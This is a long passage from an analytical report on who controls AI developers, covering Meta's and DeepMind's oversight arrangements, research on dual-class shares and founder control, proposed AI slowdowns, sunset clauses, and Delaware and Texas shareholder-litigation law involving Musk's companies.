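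The board would also like to work with other AI developers, but Engadget reported that Meta had declined to allow this. Meta's control over the board therefore also limits other developers, which could not simply hire it if they wanted to submit their chatbots to an experienced outside body. Carozza's May statement promised only to share the board's lessons with developers.

Several of Meta's AI decisions have met strong outside opposition. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and it did not reverse that decision when criticized. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after the reporters asked about them.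 The reporters had no formal power over Meta, but they changed a rule for an AI product within weeks. They could do so only because someone leaked the guidelines and almost nobody would defend them in public.

Meta has also continued to replace human moderators with automated systems, partly to save money for its AI data centres. At the 2026 meeting where shareholders' proposals failed, Zuckerberg presented AI as the centre of the company's plans, Barchart reported. Meta had released the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs that spring. Meta's advertising profits pay for much of this work, so investors cannot restrain the company simply by refusing to invest more.

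### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, expected their research to produce very powerful technology and did not want Google alone to decide how it was used. They reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the 2014 sale to Google. The two companies also reportedly signed an agreement that would have given the board control over any artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, that DeepMind built. The board held one informal meeting in 2015, and then the plan lapsed. Google never published the members' names or the terms of the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether it had broken those terms. By contrast, when the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's was sold to Unilever, it obtained independent directors who could later take Unilever to court.

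The founders next sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind. One proposal would have made it legally similar to a nonprofit, on the grounds that a single company should not control such powerful AI. The talks lasted years. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, according to Fudzilla (2021). Google objected that independence made no sense after it had spent so much money on DeepMind.

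An ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, was a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join. This gave DeepMind a say in the reviews, but every member whose affiliation is known worked for the company the board was supposed to check.

The founders had lost most of their bargaining power when they sold. They could have refused Google's money before the sale, but afterwards Google owned the company, paid for its staff and computers, and could wait. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have left the research behind. Google's position was also reasonable from its own point of view, since under the plan it would have kept paying for technology it could no longer direct. It is also unclear who would have supervised an independent DeepMind.

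Google also set up an outside council on AI ethics in 2019. Its members included the president of a conservative think tank and the head of a drone company. The choice of members provoked protests, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

Meta had at least committed some money it could not take back and given up the final decision on individual posts, whereas Google kept control of the budget, the appointments and the final decision. DeepMind later set up internal councils that review its models and recommend whether to proceed, but their recommendations do not bind Google.

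Hassabis has since defended a different approach. He said that he redirected the energy going into a "trustless negotiation" into building "real trust" with Google, and that "safety isn't about governance structures". This view has some merit, because a trusted executive can influence hundreds of everyday decisions that no contract would mention, and a hostile legal arrangement might have deprived him of that access. But trust gives him no way to enforce a promise if Google changes its mind. In 2026 he also called for a US standards body that would test frontier models and could coordinate a slowdown, so he evidently does not think that trust within companies is enough.

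### The Pentagon contract

Google's rules on military work changed after the talks ended. Its 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped these exclusions in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

Accounts of the contract differ. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes it as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports a clause against using the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but also reports that Google cannot control or veto lawful uses. The accounts differ less in practice, because Google has little means of enforcing the restriction.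 Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist quoted by Fortune (2026), said Google had also committed to modify its safety filters for the government.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes spending months opposing the agreement from inside the company. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and over 600 Google staff signed an open letter. Turner also proposed a body to review such contracts. He wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They still had the proposal when Google signed the deal, and Turner resigned. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by using his full influence, which Dean never did. Hassabis maintained that DeepMind's principles had not changed.

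Unlike Turner and his colleagues, an independent ethics board could have demanded a decision before Google signed the contract. Its members might still have approved the contract with conditions, since some people who care about AI safety support military work.

In August 2026, Google began moving DeepMind's 90-member responsibility team to the department that handles lobbying and public policy, according to the unsigned article *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. At the same time, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Some staff feared that the team would lose access to the people who build the models and would find it harder to assess the models independently.

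## Evidence from dual-class firms

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all went public with dual-class shares, as have hundreds of companies outside AI. Such share structures date back to at least 1898, when the International Silver Company authorised non-voting common shares. Researchers can therefore study many owners whom other shareholders cannot outvote. Adams and Ferreira (2026) surveyed the research in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* and found it inconclusive on whether dual-class shares make a company worth more or less.

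### The case for a secure founder

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani describe a founder with an "idiosyncratic vision", who sees value in an idea that nobody else can yet judge. The founder may be unable to prove the idea before building the product, and investors may disagree in good faith. If they can dismiss the founder after the first disappointing result, they may end a project that would have made money for them too. Secure control lets the founder finish, and investors share any profit in proportion to their equity. Aran and Pollman note that Google's founders told investors in the company's prospectus to expect "moonshots" that might fail or take a long time to pay off.

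Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao modeled a similar idea mathematically in 2012. In their model, a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. If each share carries one vote, weak early results can lead to a fight for control, which tempts the founder to choose the quick project. Dual-class shares remove that temptation, but they also let an untalented founder slack off without losing the job. The model predicts that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class shares in industries where slow projects are worth the most, which fits the recent popularity of such shares among technology companies.

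In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, a commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Tian (2026) argues that a concentrated owner can also keep hired managers in check. When thousands of small investors own a company, none of them has much reason to supervise the chief executive, but an owner with most of the votes can dismiss a bad manager at once. The argument fits Alphabet fairly well, because Page and Brin leave its management to a hired chief executive. At SpaceX and Meta, the owner is the chief executive, so the argument doesn't apply to the person at the top.

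Dual-class shares might even make a founder easier to replace. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a company with one vote per share, and someone more capable wants to take over. The newcomer has to buy much of that 40%, and the founder, who knows the company's prospects better, may demand so high a price that the deal fails. If a small block of high-vote shares carries control, the newcomer needs to buy much less. Daniel Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner showed in 2015 that control can always pass to the more capable person if votes can be sold without any equity. A newcomer could hardly take over SpaceX this way, because a Class B share generally loses its extra votes when Musk sells it.

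Founders who cannot keep control may also raise less money from the public. An AI developer that stayed private for this reason would disclose much less to outsiders. SpaceX and Anthropic described their voting arrangements in detail because they were selling shares.

### Slowing down without shareholders' permission

An owner whom shareholders cannot dismiss could delay a model, turn away a customer or spend more on safety without asking them. The wedge between the owner's votes and equity also makes these choices cheaper for the owner. If a delay costs the company $1 billion, an owner with 10% of the equity bears only $100 million of the loss. But an owner who cares more about being first than about safety bears the same small share of the loss from a reckless decision, so the argument for this kind of control depends heavily on who the owner is.

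Events in 2026 partly tested the argument. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards were in place (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

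On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, called for slower gains in AI capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The other two require cooperation from other companies or governments.

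Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk has the most secure control of the four, but Berkowitz reports only that he endorsed the essay ("Dario is right"), not that he committed to slowing down. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board, so public shareholders could not have dismissed him for being cautious. If he meant what he said, he expected them to make the safety work harder in some other way, perhaps through the share price. That suggests voting control may not be enough to protect a cautious company.

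On 30 November, Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) instead describes a pause in general releases, which is a different measure because a company can hold back a finished model while training the next one.

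These steps probably disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat, and it announced them twelve days after the price of its share sale. They also went further than its prospectus had led some readers to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI.

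Even so, this is thin evidence for founder control. The chief executive of an ordinary company could also order a six-week delay, and the business judgment rule would normally protect a board that agreed. Voting control would protect an owner if a delay lasted long enough for shareholders to revolt. It would not protect the owner from competitors, though, and the laboratories' leaders and staff mostly blamed competition for their reluctance to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals.

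In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says it doesn't always. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving Amodei so much power, and points out that his company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. An owner who doesn't need permission to slow down could also reverse that decision alone.

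### Why the costs may grow

Bebchuk and Kastiel argued against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it first sells shares. But a founder who lists a company at 30 could still control it at 80, and over those decades the market and the technology change and the founder ages. The founder may also leave the votes to an heir.

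Founders also tend to sell or give away shares, and a smaller stake gives them less reason to avoid harming the company. It also gives them less reason to surrender their extra votes, so the owners who do the most damage may be the least willing to give up control.

A second objection applies from the first day. Adams and Ferreira point out that an arrangement that protects founders when they are right also protects them when they are wrong. Directors, an activist investor or a hostile bidder may be able to force a change at an ordinary company, but they usually cannot do so against a majority owner.

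If dual-class shares prevented all such correction, chief executives should last much longer at companies that have them. The evidence is mixed. Aran, Pollman and Brian Broughman compared 79 dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with twice as many similar single-class companies. The median chief executive left after 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explain the whole gap. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones, while the annual chance that a chief executive left for another reason was about the same in both groups, at 7.0% and 7.6%.

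Adams and Ferreira reached a similar result with 466 dual-class companies. They estimated that the chief executive at the time of listing would hold the job for 6.2 of the next ten years at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a single-class one. The difference could easily be due to chance.

These averages are a poor guide to Musk or Zuckerberg. Laura Field and Michelle Lowry studied US listings from 1988 to 2017 and found that the chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of the dual-class companies. At many of these companies, someone else could dismiss the chief executive. The study of 79 companies found no link between a chief executive's voting power and the chance of leaving, but a real link would be easy to miss in such a small sample.

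### Votes, equity and company value

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick assembled the first comprehensive record of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. They measured value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. After accounting for industry and other characteristics, they found that q was generally lower at companies with a larger gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. Within the dual-class group, q was higher where insiders owned more equity and lower where they held more votes.

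This pattern does not establish cause, so the researchers also used instrumental variables, which should affect whether a company adopts dual-class shares but have no other effect on its value. One was whether the company bore a person's name. Such companies were more likely to have dual-class shares, but the name also suggests that a founder or family works in the business, which can affect value directly. In the instrumental-variable estimates, the effect of votes almost vanished, while the effect of equity mostly remained. The study is therefore better evidence that a large financial stake raises a company's value than that extra votes lower it.

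Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie used the same list of companies to study how outside shareholders lose money. Their largest sample had 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, at which insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the equity. Where insiders' share of the votes was higher relative to their share of the equity, an extra dollar of company cash was worth less to outside shareholders, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it. At these companies, chief executives also earned more, large investments added less to the value of the shares, share prices reacted worse to acquisitions, and managers were less likely to abandon a deal that investors disliked.

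All these patterns were stronger where insiders held more than half of the votes, as they do at several AI developers with tens of billions of dollars to spend. But the researchers did not try to separate cause from effect. Their ratio of votes to equity can also be high because an owner has many votes or because the owner has a small stake, so the small stake could again be the real problem. For example, the ratio is 3 both for an owner with 60% of the votes and 20% of the equity and for one with 90% of the votes and 30% of the equity.

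### Young companies and old ones

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of them with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that listed in the same industry within two years. At the end of the first year, average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found the premium lasted about six years. From the seventh year, dual-class companies had a q about 0.2 lower than their matches.

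Only companies whose founder-manager was younger than 49 were valued at a premium when they listed. Musk was 54 when SpaceX listed. Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the average wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount was concentrated among companies where the wedge had widened, which is broadly consistent with Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument.

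Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium of about 9% over comparable single-class companies, but lost more of their value as they aged. Their profit margins, productivity and innovation also declined relative to those of single-class companies.

Kim and Michaely also looked at share prices around changes in voting structure. When a young company announced a switch to dual-class shares, its price rose by about 3.5% more than expected, but at mature companies the price fell. Returning to a single class raised the price by 4.4% at mature companies and had no effect at young ones. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different companies, but companies choose when to make these changes and may do so when they expect investors to approve.

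Evidence from Belgium comes from changes that companies did not choose. In the 1930s the Brussels stock exchange put one asterisk beside companies that had been dual-class from the start and two beside those that had switched later. Parliament then abolished dual-class structures in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues found that the late adopters' share prices fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when the ban came. The early adopters' prices did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly at the ban. Adams and Ferreira warn that the study did not allow for the way many companies' shares move together on the day of such news. It is also unclear how well the early and late adopters correspond to young and mature companies elsewhere.

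Together, these studies are decent evidence that the benefits of founder control fade, but they can't be used to predict reliably when that will happen for any one founder. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, and both have grown enormously since their seventh year on the market.

### Three-year returns

The figures most favorable to founder control come from *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter 2026), which covers 9,253 US listings from 1980 to 2024. Ritter calculated the returns to investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading and held for three years, or until the company left the market or the data ended, if that came sooner. He also compared each company with an established one of similar market value and price relative to book value.

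| Type of company | Listings | Average return | Compared with the market (points) | Compared with similar companies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

Dual-class technology companies beat similar stocks by about 19 points, while single-class technology companies trailed similar stocks by 2.4. Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies performed almost equally badly, so dual-class shares do not seem to help companies in general.

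The dual-class technology companies also tend to have listed more recently. By Ritter's yearly counts, about 48% of them listed in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. His comparison adjusts for a company's size and valuation but not its industry, so some of the gap may reflect how technology shares performed in different decades. A few huge successes can also raise the average of 309 companies a lot. Three years is also too short to test an argument about founders who stay too long.

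High returns can be a sign that investors distrust an owner. If investors worry about mistreatment, they pay less for the shares, and anyone who buys at the low price earns more if the mistreatment does not happen. Anderson and colleagues studied large US companies from 2001 to 2017 and found that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in non-family, single-class companies. They interpret the difference as payment for the risk of having a controlling owner. A study described on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) also found that dual-class companies had lower valuations but better operating performance, and returns at least as good as those of similar companies. Its author suspects that the market is too pessimistic about dual-class companies, and returns alone cannot show whether this explanation or the one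 based on risk is right.

### Which founders get control

A founder whom investors compete to fund can ask for ten votes per share and get them, while a founder with only one offer may have to accept ordinary shares. If the first founder's company does better, the extra votes may have had nothing to do with it. Cremers and colleagues could match companies on industry, size and profits, but not on how promising investors thought they were. They acknowledge that companies in high demand may get both a high price and dual-class terms.

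Aggarwal and colleagues found good evidence of this kind of bargaining in nearly 6,000 US listings from 1994 to 2019. Founder control was more common when private investors had more money to offer, which gave founders an alternative to going public. After cloud computing began to spread in 2006 and let software and web companies start with less capital, founder control became markedly more common at these companies than at others. Founders therefore took more control when they needed investors less, but these findings do not show whether their companies did better or worse as a result.

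Selection can also work in the other direction, because a founder who expects to perform badly has a strong reason to want protection from dismissal.

The types of companies with dual-class shares have also changed. Family and media businesses dominated from 1995 to 2002, whereas founder-led technology companies account for the recent growth. Scott Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s traded at lower prices relative to earnings than single-class ones, at listing and in each of the next five years. Cremers and colleagues found an early premium in their longer sample. Both results may be correct for the companies they cover.

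### Harm to people who own no shares

These studies measure share prices, returns, profits, pay and job tenure, but not harm to outsiders. A decision can raise a company's value while harming other people. Suppose releasing a model early earns its developer $500 million and causes $2 billion of damage to other people, who recover $100 million in court. Shareholders gain $400 million from the release. Postponing it would count against the owner in every study of company value, even though the damage prevented would far exceed the profit lost.

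A premium for young founders or a discount for old ones therefore does not show which founders can be trusted with dangerous technology or whose companies are more dangerous. The research also cannot show that an AI developer would be safer if ordinary shareholders controlled it. The point that applies best to AI developers is that an owner with a small stake has weak incentives.

### Sunsets

Sunset clauses are meant to keep the early benefits of founder control and avoid the later drawbacks. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a fixed term, which shareholders unconnected to the owner could vote to extend. Chemmanur and Jiao suggested reducing an owner's extra votes at companies that perform badly for a long time. Other sunsets take effect when a founder dies, leaves, or sells enough shares. For example, Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's special founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer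 than three of the seven founders remain.

The pension officials who wrote to SpaceX wanted its extra votes to end within seven years. Cremers and colleagues found that the premium turned into a discount at about that point, and they support time limits that take effect no earlier than the seventh year. Few companies give up their dual-class structure without a time limit. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies in the study moved to a single class within nine years, and the rate fell after the sixth year, just as the case for change grew stronger.

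Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset provision, but most of these provisions depended on the owner selling shares or falling below a certain stake, so the owner could largely decide whether they took effect. Kim and Michaely suggest that an age limit, or a regular vote by the low-vote shareholders, would be harder to avoid. Founders strong enough to demand control can usually refuse such terms. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were substantially less likely than other dual-class companies to accept sunsets based on time or ownership.

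There is little direct evidence on what happens when a time limit forces an owner to give up control. The share price increases followed changes that owners made voluntarily. The Belgian ban is a closer comparison because it applied to everyone, but it happened more than 90 years ago. A known deadline could also change an owner's behaviour beforehand, for example by encouraging them to sell the company or rush to finish a favourite project.

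At an AI developer, a sunset also risks passing control to shareholders who are less cautious than the founder. Most of Meta's outside shareholders voted against both AI proposals in 2026. A founder who was holding back a dangerous model could lose control to investors who wanted to sell it. If the founder is reckless, the problem is how long the sunset takes to come into effect. A seven-year limit adopted at SpaceX's listing would have left Musk in control until 2033.

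## Tesla, Delaware and Texas

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controlling owner may still be able to sue. The law professor de Fontenay, in *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma*, calls the threat of such a suit the only material check on a controlling owner, because hostile bids and contested board elections are useless against someone who controls the votes. Several cases that tested this check involved Elon Musk. Delaware and Texas have since changed their company law in ways that favour controlling owners.

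### An overpriced purchase

Suppose an AI laboratory pays $30 billion for a business worth $20 billion, and the laboratory's controlling owner holds 40% of its equity and 90% of the seller's. He receives $9 billion of the $10 billion overpayment and bears $4 billion of it through his stake in the laboratory, so he gains $5 billion. The laboratory's other shareholders lose $6 billion, and the seller's other shareholders gain $1 billion.

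An owner who holds a fraction *b* of the buyer, here the laboratory, and *s* of the seller gains (*s* − *b*) times the overpayment. He profits whenever *s* is larger than *b*, so a smaller stake in the laboratory makes the deal more tempting. With 13% of the laboratory, roughly Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, he would gain $7.7 billion from the same overpayment.

Delaware courts traditionally apply a test called "entire fairness" to such deals. The owner must show that the company reached the deal fairly and paid a fair price. Judges look at who proposed the deal and when, who bargained for the company, and what the directors and shareholders knew. If the owner could not justify the $30 billion, a court could order him to repay $10 billion to the laboratory. The minority's shares would recover their $6 billion of lost value. The owner would end up $1 billion worse off than if he had never made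 the deal, because his repayment would include the money that went to the seller's other shareholders.

This is a weak deterrent unless suits usually succeed. The owner gains $5 billion if he keeps the money and loses $1 billion if a court makes him repay it. Leaving aside legal costs and reputation, the deal is worth trying unless the chance of repayment is more than five in six.

Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar panel company SolarCity is the closest real case. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, and Tesla shareholders accused him of pressing Tesla's board to rescue his investment. They sought up to $13 billion, but a Delaware judge ruled for Musk, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules for Elon Musk in $13 Billion Lawsuit Over Tesla-SolarCity Deal* (2022). Tesla had not used an independent committee, and the judge criticised Musk's involvement in the process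 but found the price fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023. Musk owned about 22% of each company, so by the formula above he had almost nothing to gain directly from an overpayment, though he had other reasons to want SolarCity to survive.

A company can reduce the risk of such a suit by giving someone other than the owner a real chance to refuse the deal. An independent committee of directors can bargain over the price or turn the deal down. If the committee got the price down to $22 billion, the owner's gain would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion and the minority's loss from $6 billion to $1.2 billion.

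A majority-of-the-minority vote goes directly to the shareholders who would bear the loss. Suppose each share has one vote and holders of 80% of the minority's shares vote. In an ordinary vote, the owner would need support from holders of just over 4% of the laboratory's shares, besides his own 40%. With his shares excluded, he would need just over 24%. The shareholders also need honest information, since they cannot tell that $30 billion is too much if the company hides the valuation.

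### The Tesla pay case

In March 2018 Tesla's board and shareholders approved a pay plan that gave Musk options on 1% of the company's shares for each of twelve sets of targets the company met. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) reports that Tesla had met all the targets by January 2023. The plaintiff calculated that the options were worth more than $51 billion at the time of the first ruling.

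Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued in June 2018. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for him in *Tornetta v. Musk*. According to *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, she held that Musk controlled Tesla with only 21.9% of its shares and that the approval process was flawed. Two of the directors who negotiated for Tesla, Ira Ehrenpreis and Antonio Gracias, had known Musk for 15 years or more. Both now sit on SpaceX's board.

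McCormick found that Tesla's other shareholders had approved the plan without proper information, because the company had told them that key directors were independent when they were not. Musk had to prove that the plan was fair, and she decided that he had not and cancelled the whole award. The award paid nothing unless Tesla grew enormously, which it did. But Musk's existing stake already gave him about $11 billion for every $50 billion added to Tesla's value, so it was unclear why he needed so much more to keep working.

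Tesla then sent shareholders a copy of McCormick's ruling and held another vote. A majority of the disinterested shares backed the plan in June 2024, but McCormick would not change her decision. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* explains her reasoning that a company cannot use a vote held after the trial as a defence.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award on 19 December 2025. Cancelling a contract is supposed to put both sides back where they started. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) reports that the court held this was impossible because Musk had already done years of work and would have received nothing for it. Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* reports that the court awarded $1 in damages and replaced the $345 million fee for the plaintiff's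 lawyers with expenses and four times the value of their time.

The Supreme Court justices agreed only about the remedy. They wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination", as O’Connell (2025) notes in *Current Month (December 2025)*, and they left in place McCormick's finding that Tesla's board had breached its duty, without endorsing her reasons. Tornetta's lawyers claimed a partial victory. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025) overstates the result by saying that the court affirmed the finding.

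Musk kept the entire award after seven and a half years of litigation. If a court had blocked the plan in 2018, it would not have had to consider work he had already done. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk’s 2018 Tesla Incentive Package* reports that Tesla's shareholders approved another plan, worth up to $1 trillion, in November 2025, before the appeal was decided.

### What Delaware changed

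After the 2024 ruling, Musk told other companies not to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla left for Texas. Delaware earns much of its revenue from company fees. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) took effect there in March 2025. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state in the later court challenge, names the fear of companies leaving and the need to protect those fees among the concerns behind the bill.

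SB 21 makes it easier for a company to avoid fairness review. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controlling owner who takes a special benefit needs approval from both an independent committee and a vote of the minority shareholders before judges will defer. Under the new law, either approval is enough for most deals. DeSantis, in *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*, explains that an owner who takes the company private by buying out the public shareholders still needs both approvals.

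| Protection used in the $30 billion purchase | Before SB 21 | Under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Owner must prove fairness | Owner must prove fairness |
| Independent committee only | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Court defers |
| Minority vote only | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Court defers |
| Both | Court defers | Court defers |

The protections still have conditions. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* says the directors must be properly informed and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, the company needs a committee of at least two directors who do not. Shareholders must be properly informed and vote without coercion.

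SB 21, enacted in 2025, also narrowed the definition of a controller. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would now fall short of the law's one-third minimum. A shareholder could still object that Tesla's directors had conflicts of their own. But the law presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock-exchange rules, and Sidley reports that in June 2026 the Court of Chancery called this presumption "heightened".

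Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution. He had sued over a $117 million purchase from Clearway's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power and wiped out shareholders' existing claims, since SB 21 applied to past deals unless a suit was pending by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). The justices placed the law within the "broad and ample sweep" of legislative power, according to Spotlight Delaware.

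The new protections can fail in court. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes a case in which a company told its shareholders that the chief executive was kept out of merger talks. But he had allegedly received confidential papers from the committee and attended a board meeting about the negotiations. The court refused to rely on the shareholders' vote at that early stage of the case, because shareholders would have wanted to know about his alleged involvement.

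A harder test came on 16 October 2026, when the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, two co-founders of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the plaintiffs had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the committee acted to appease the founders. Tian (2026), writing with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, objects that the judge doubted the directors' good faith despite finding them independent and not negligent. The judge cited, among other things, the directors' use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper. Tian argues that under earlier cases bad faith requires knowing wrongdoing, not just weak bargaining.

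This objection has some force, because the legislature plainly wanted courts to defer more often. But formally independent directors can still give a founder whatever he wants, and a committee protects nobody if it never seriously considers refusing. The judge also acted before the plan took effect, which avoided the problem that defeated Tornetta. Cloudflare has appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court, and Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) describes the appeal as expedited. The result could soon matter to an AI developer, because the same court has set a January hearing on a similar dispute over Meta's plan to create non-voting shares, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

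### Texas and the xAI lawsuits

In May 2025, Texas went further than Delaware in restricting shareholder suits. It now lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, for shareholders who bring a derivative suit. Shareholders must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law to hold directors liable. A company can restrict suits to Texas courts and require shareholders to waive a jury trial.

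Tesla adopted the 3% threshold within days, when a stake of that size was worth more than $30 billion. At a company valued at $1.75 trillion, as SpaceX was at its listing, a 3% stake is worth $52.5 billion. In the example of the overpriced purchase, an investor with 2% of the laboratory would bear $200 million of the loss and could sue only by joining with other shareholders to reach 3%.

The threshold also affects a dispute about who should have owned Musk's AI business. Musk founded xAI in 2023 while he was running Tesla, which develops AI for cars and robots. Directors and executives may not take business opportunities that properly belong to their company. In June 2024 Rhode Island's public pension fund sued on Tesla's behalf, claiming that Musk had done this. A Cleveland pension fund and two other investors brought a similar suit, alleging that he had hired Tesla staff for xAI, diverted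 microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products.

Musk's January 2024 post about not wanting to build AI at Tesla without more voting power may help the plaintiffs, since it suggests he thought Tesla could build AI. He could answer that a chatbot company is a different business from a carmaker. No court has decided the question, because the case became a dispute over where it should be heard.

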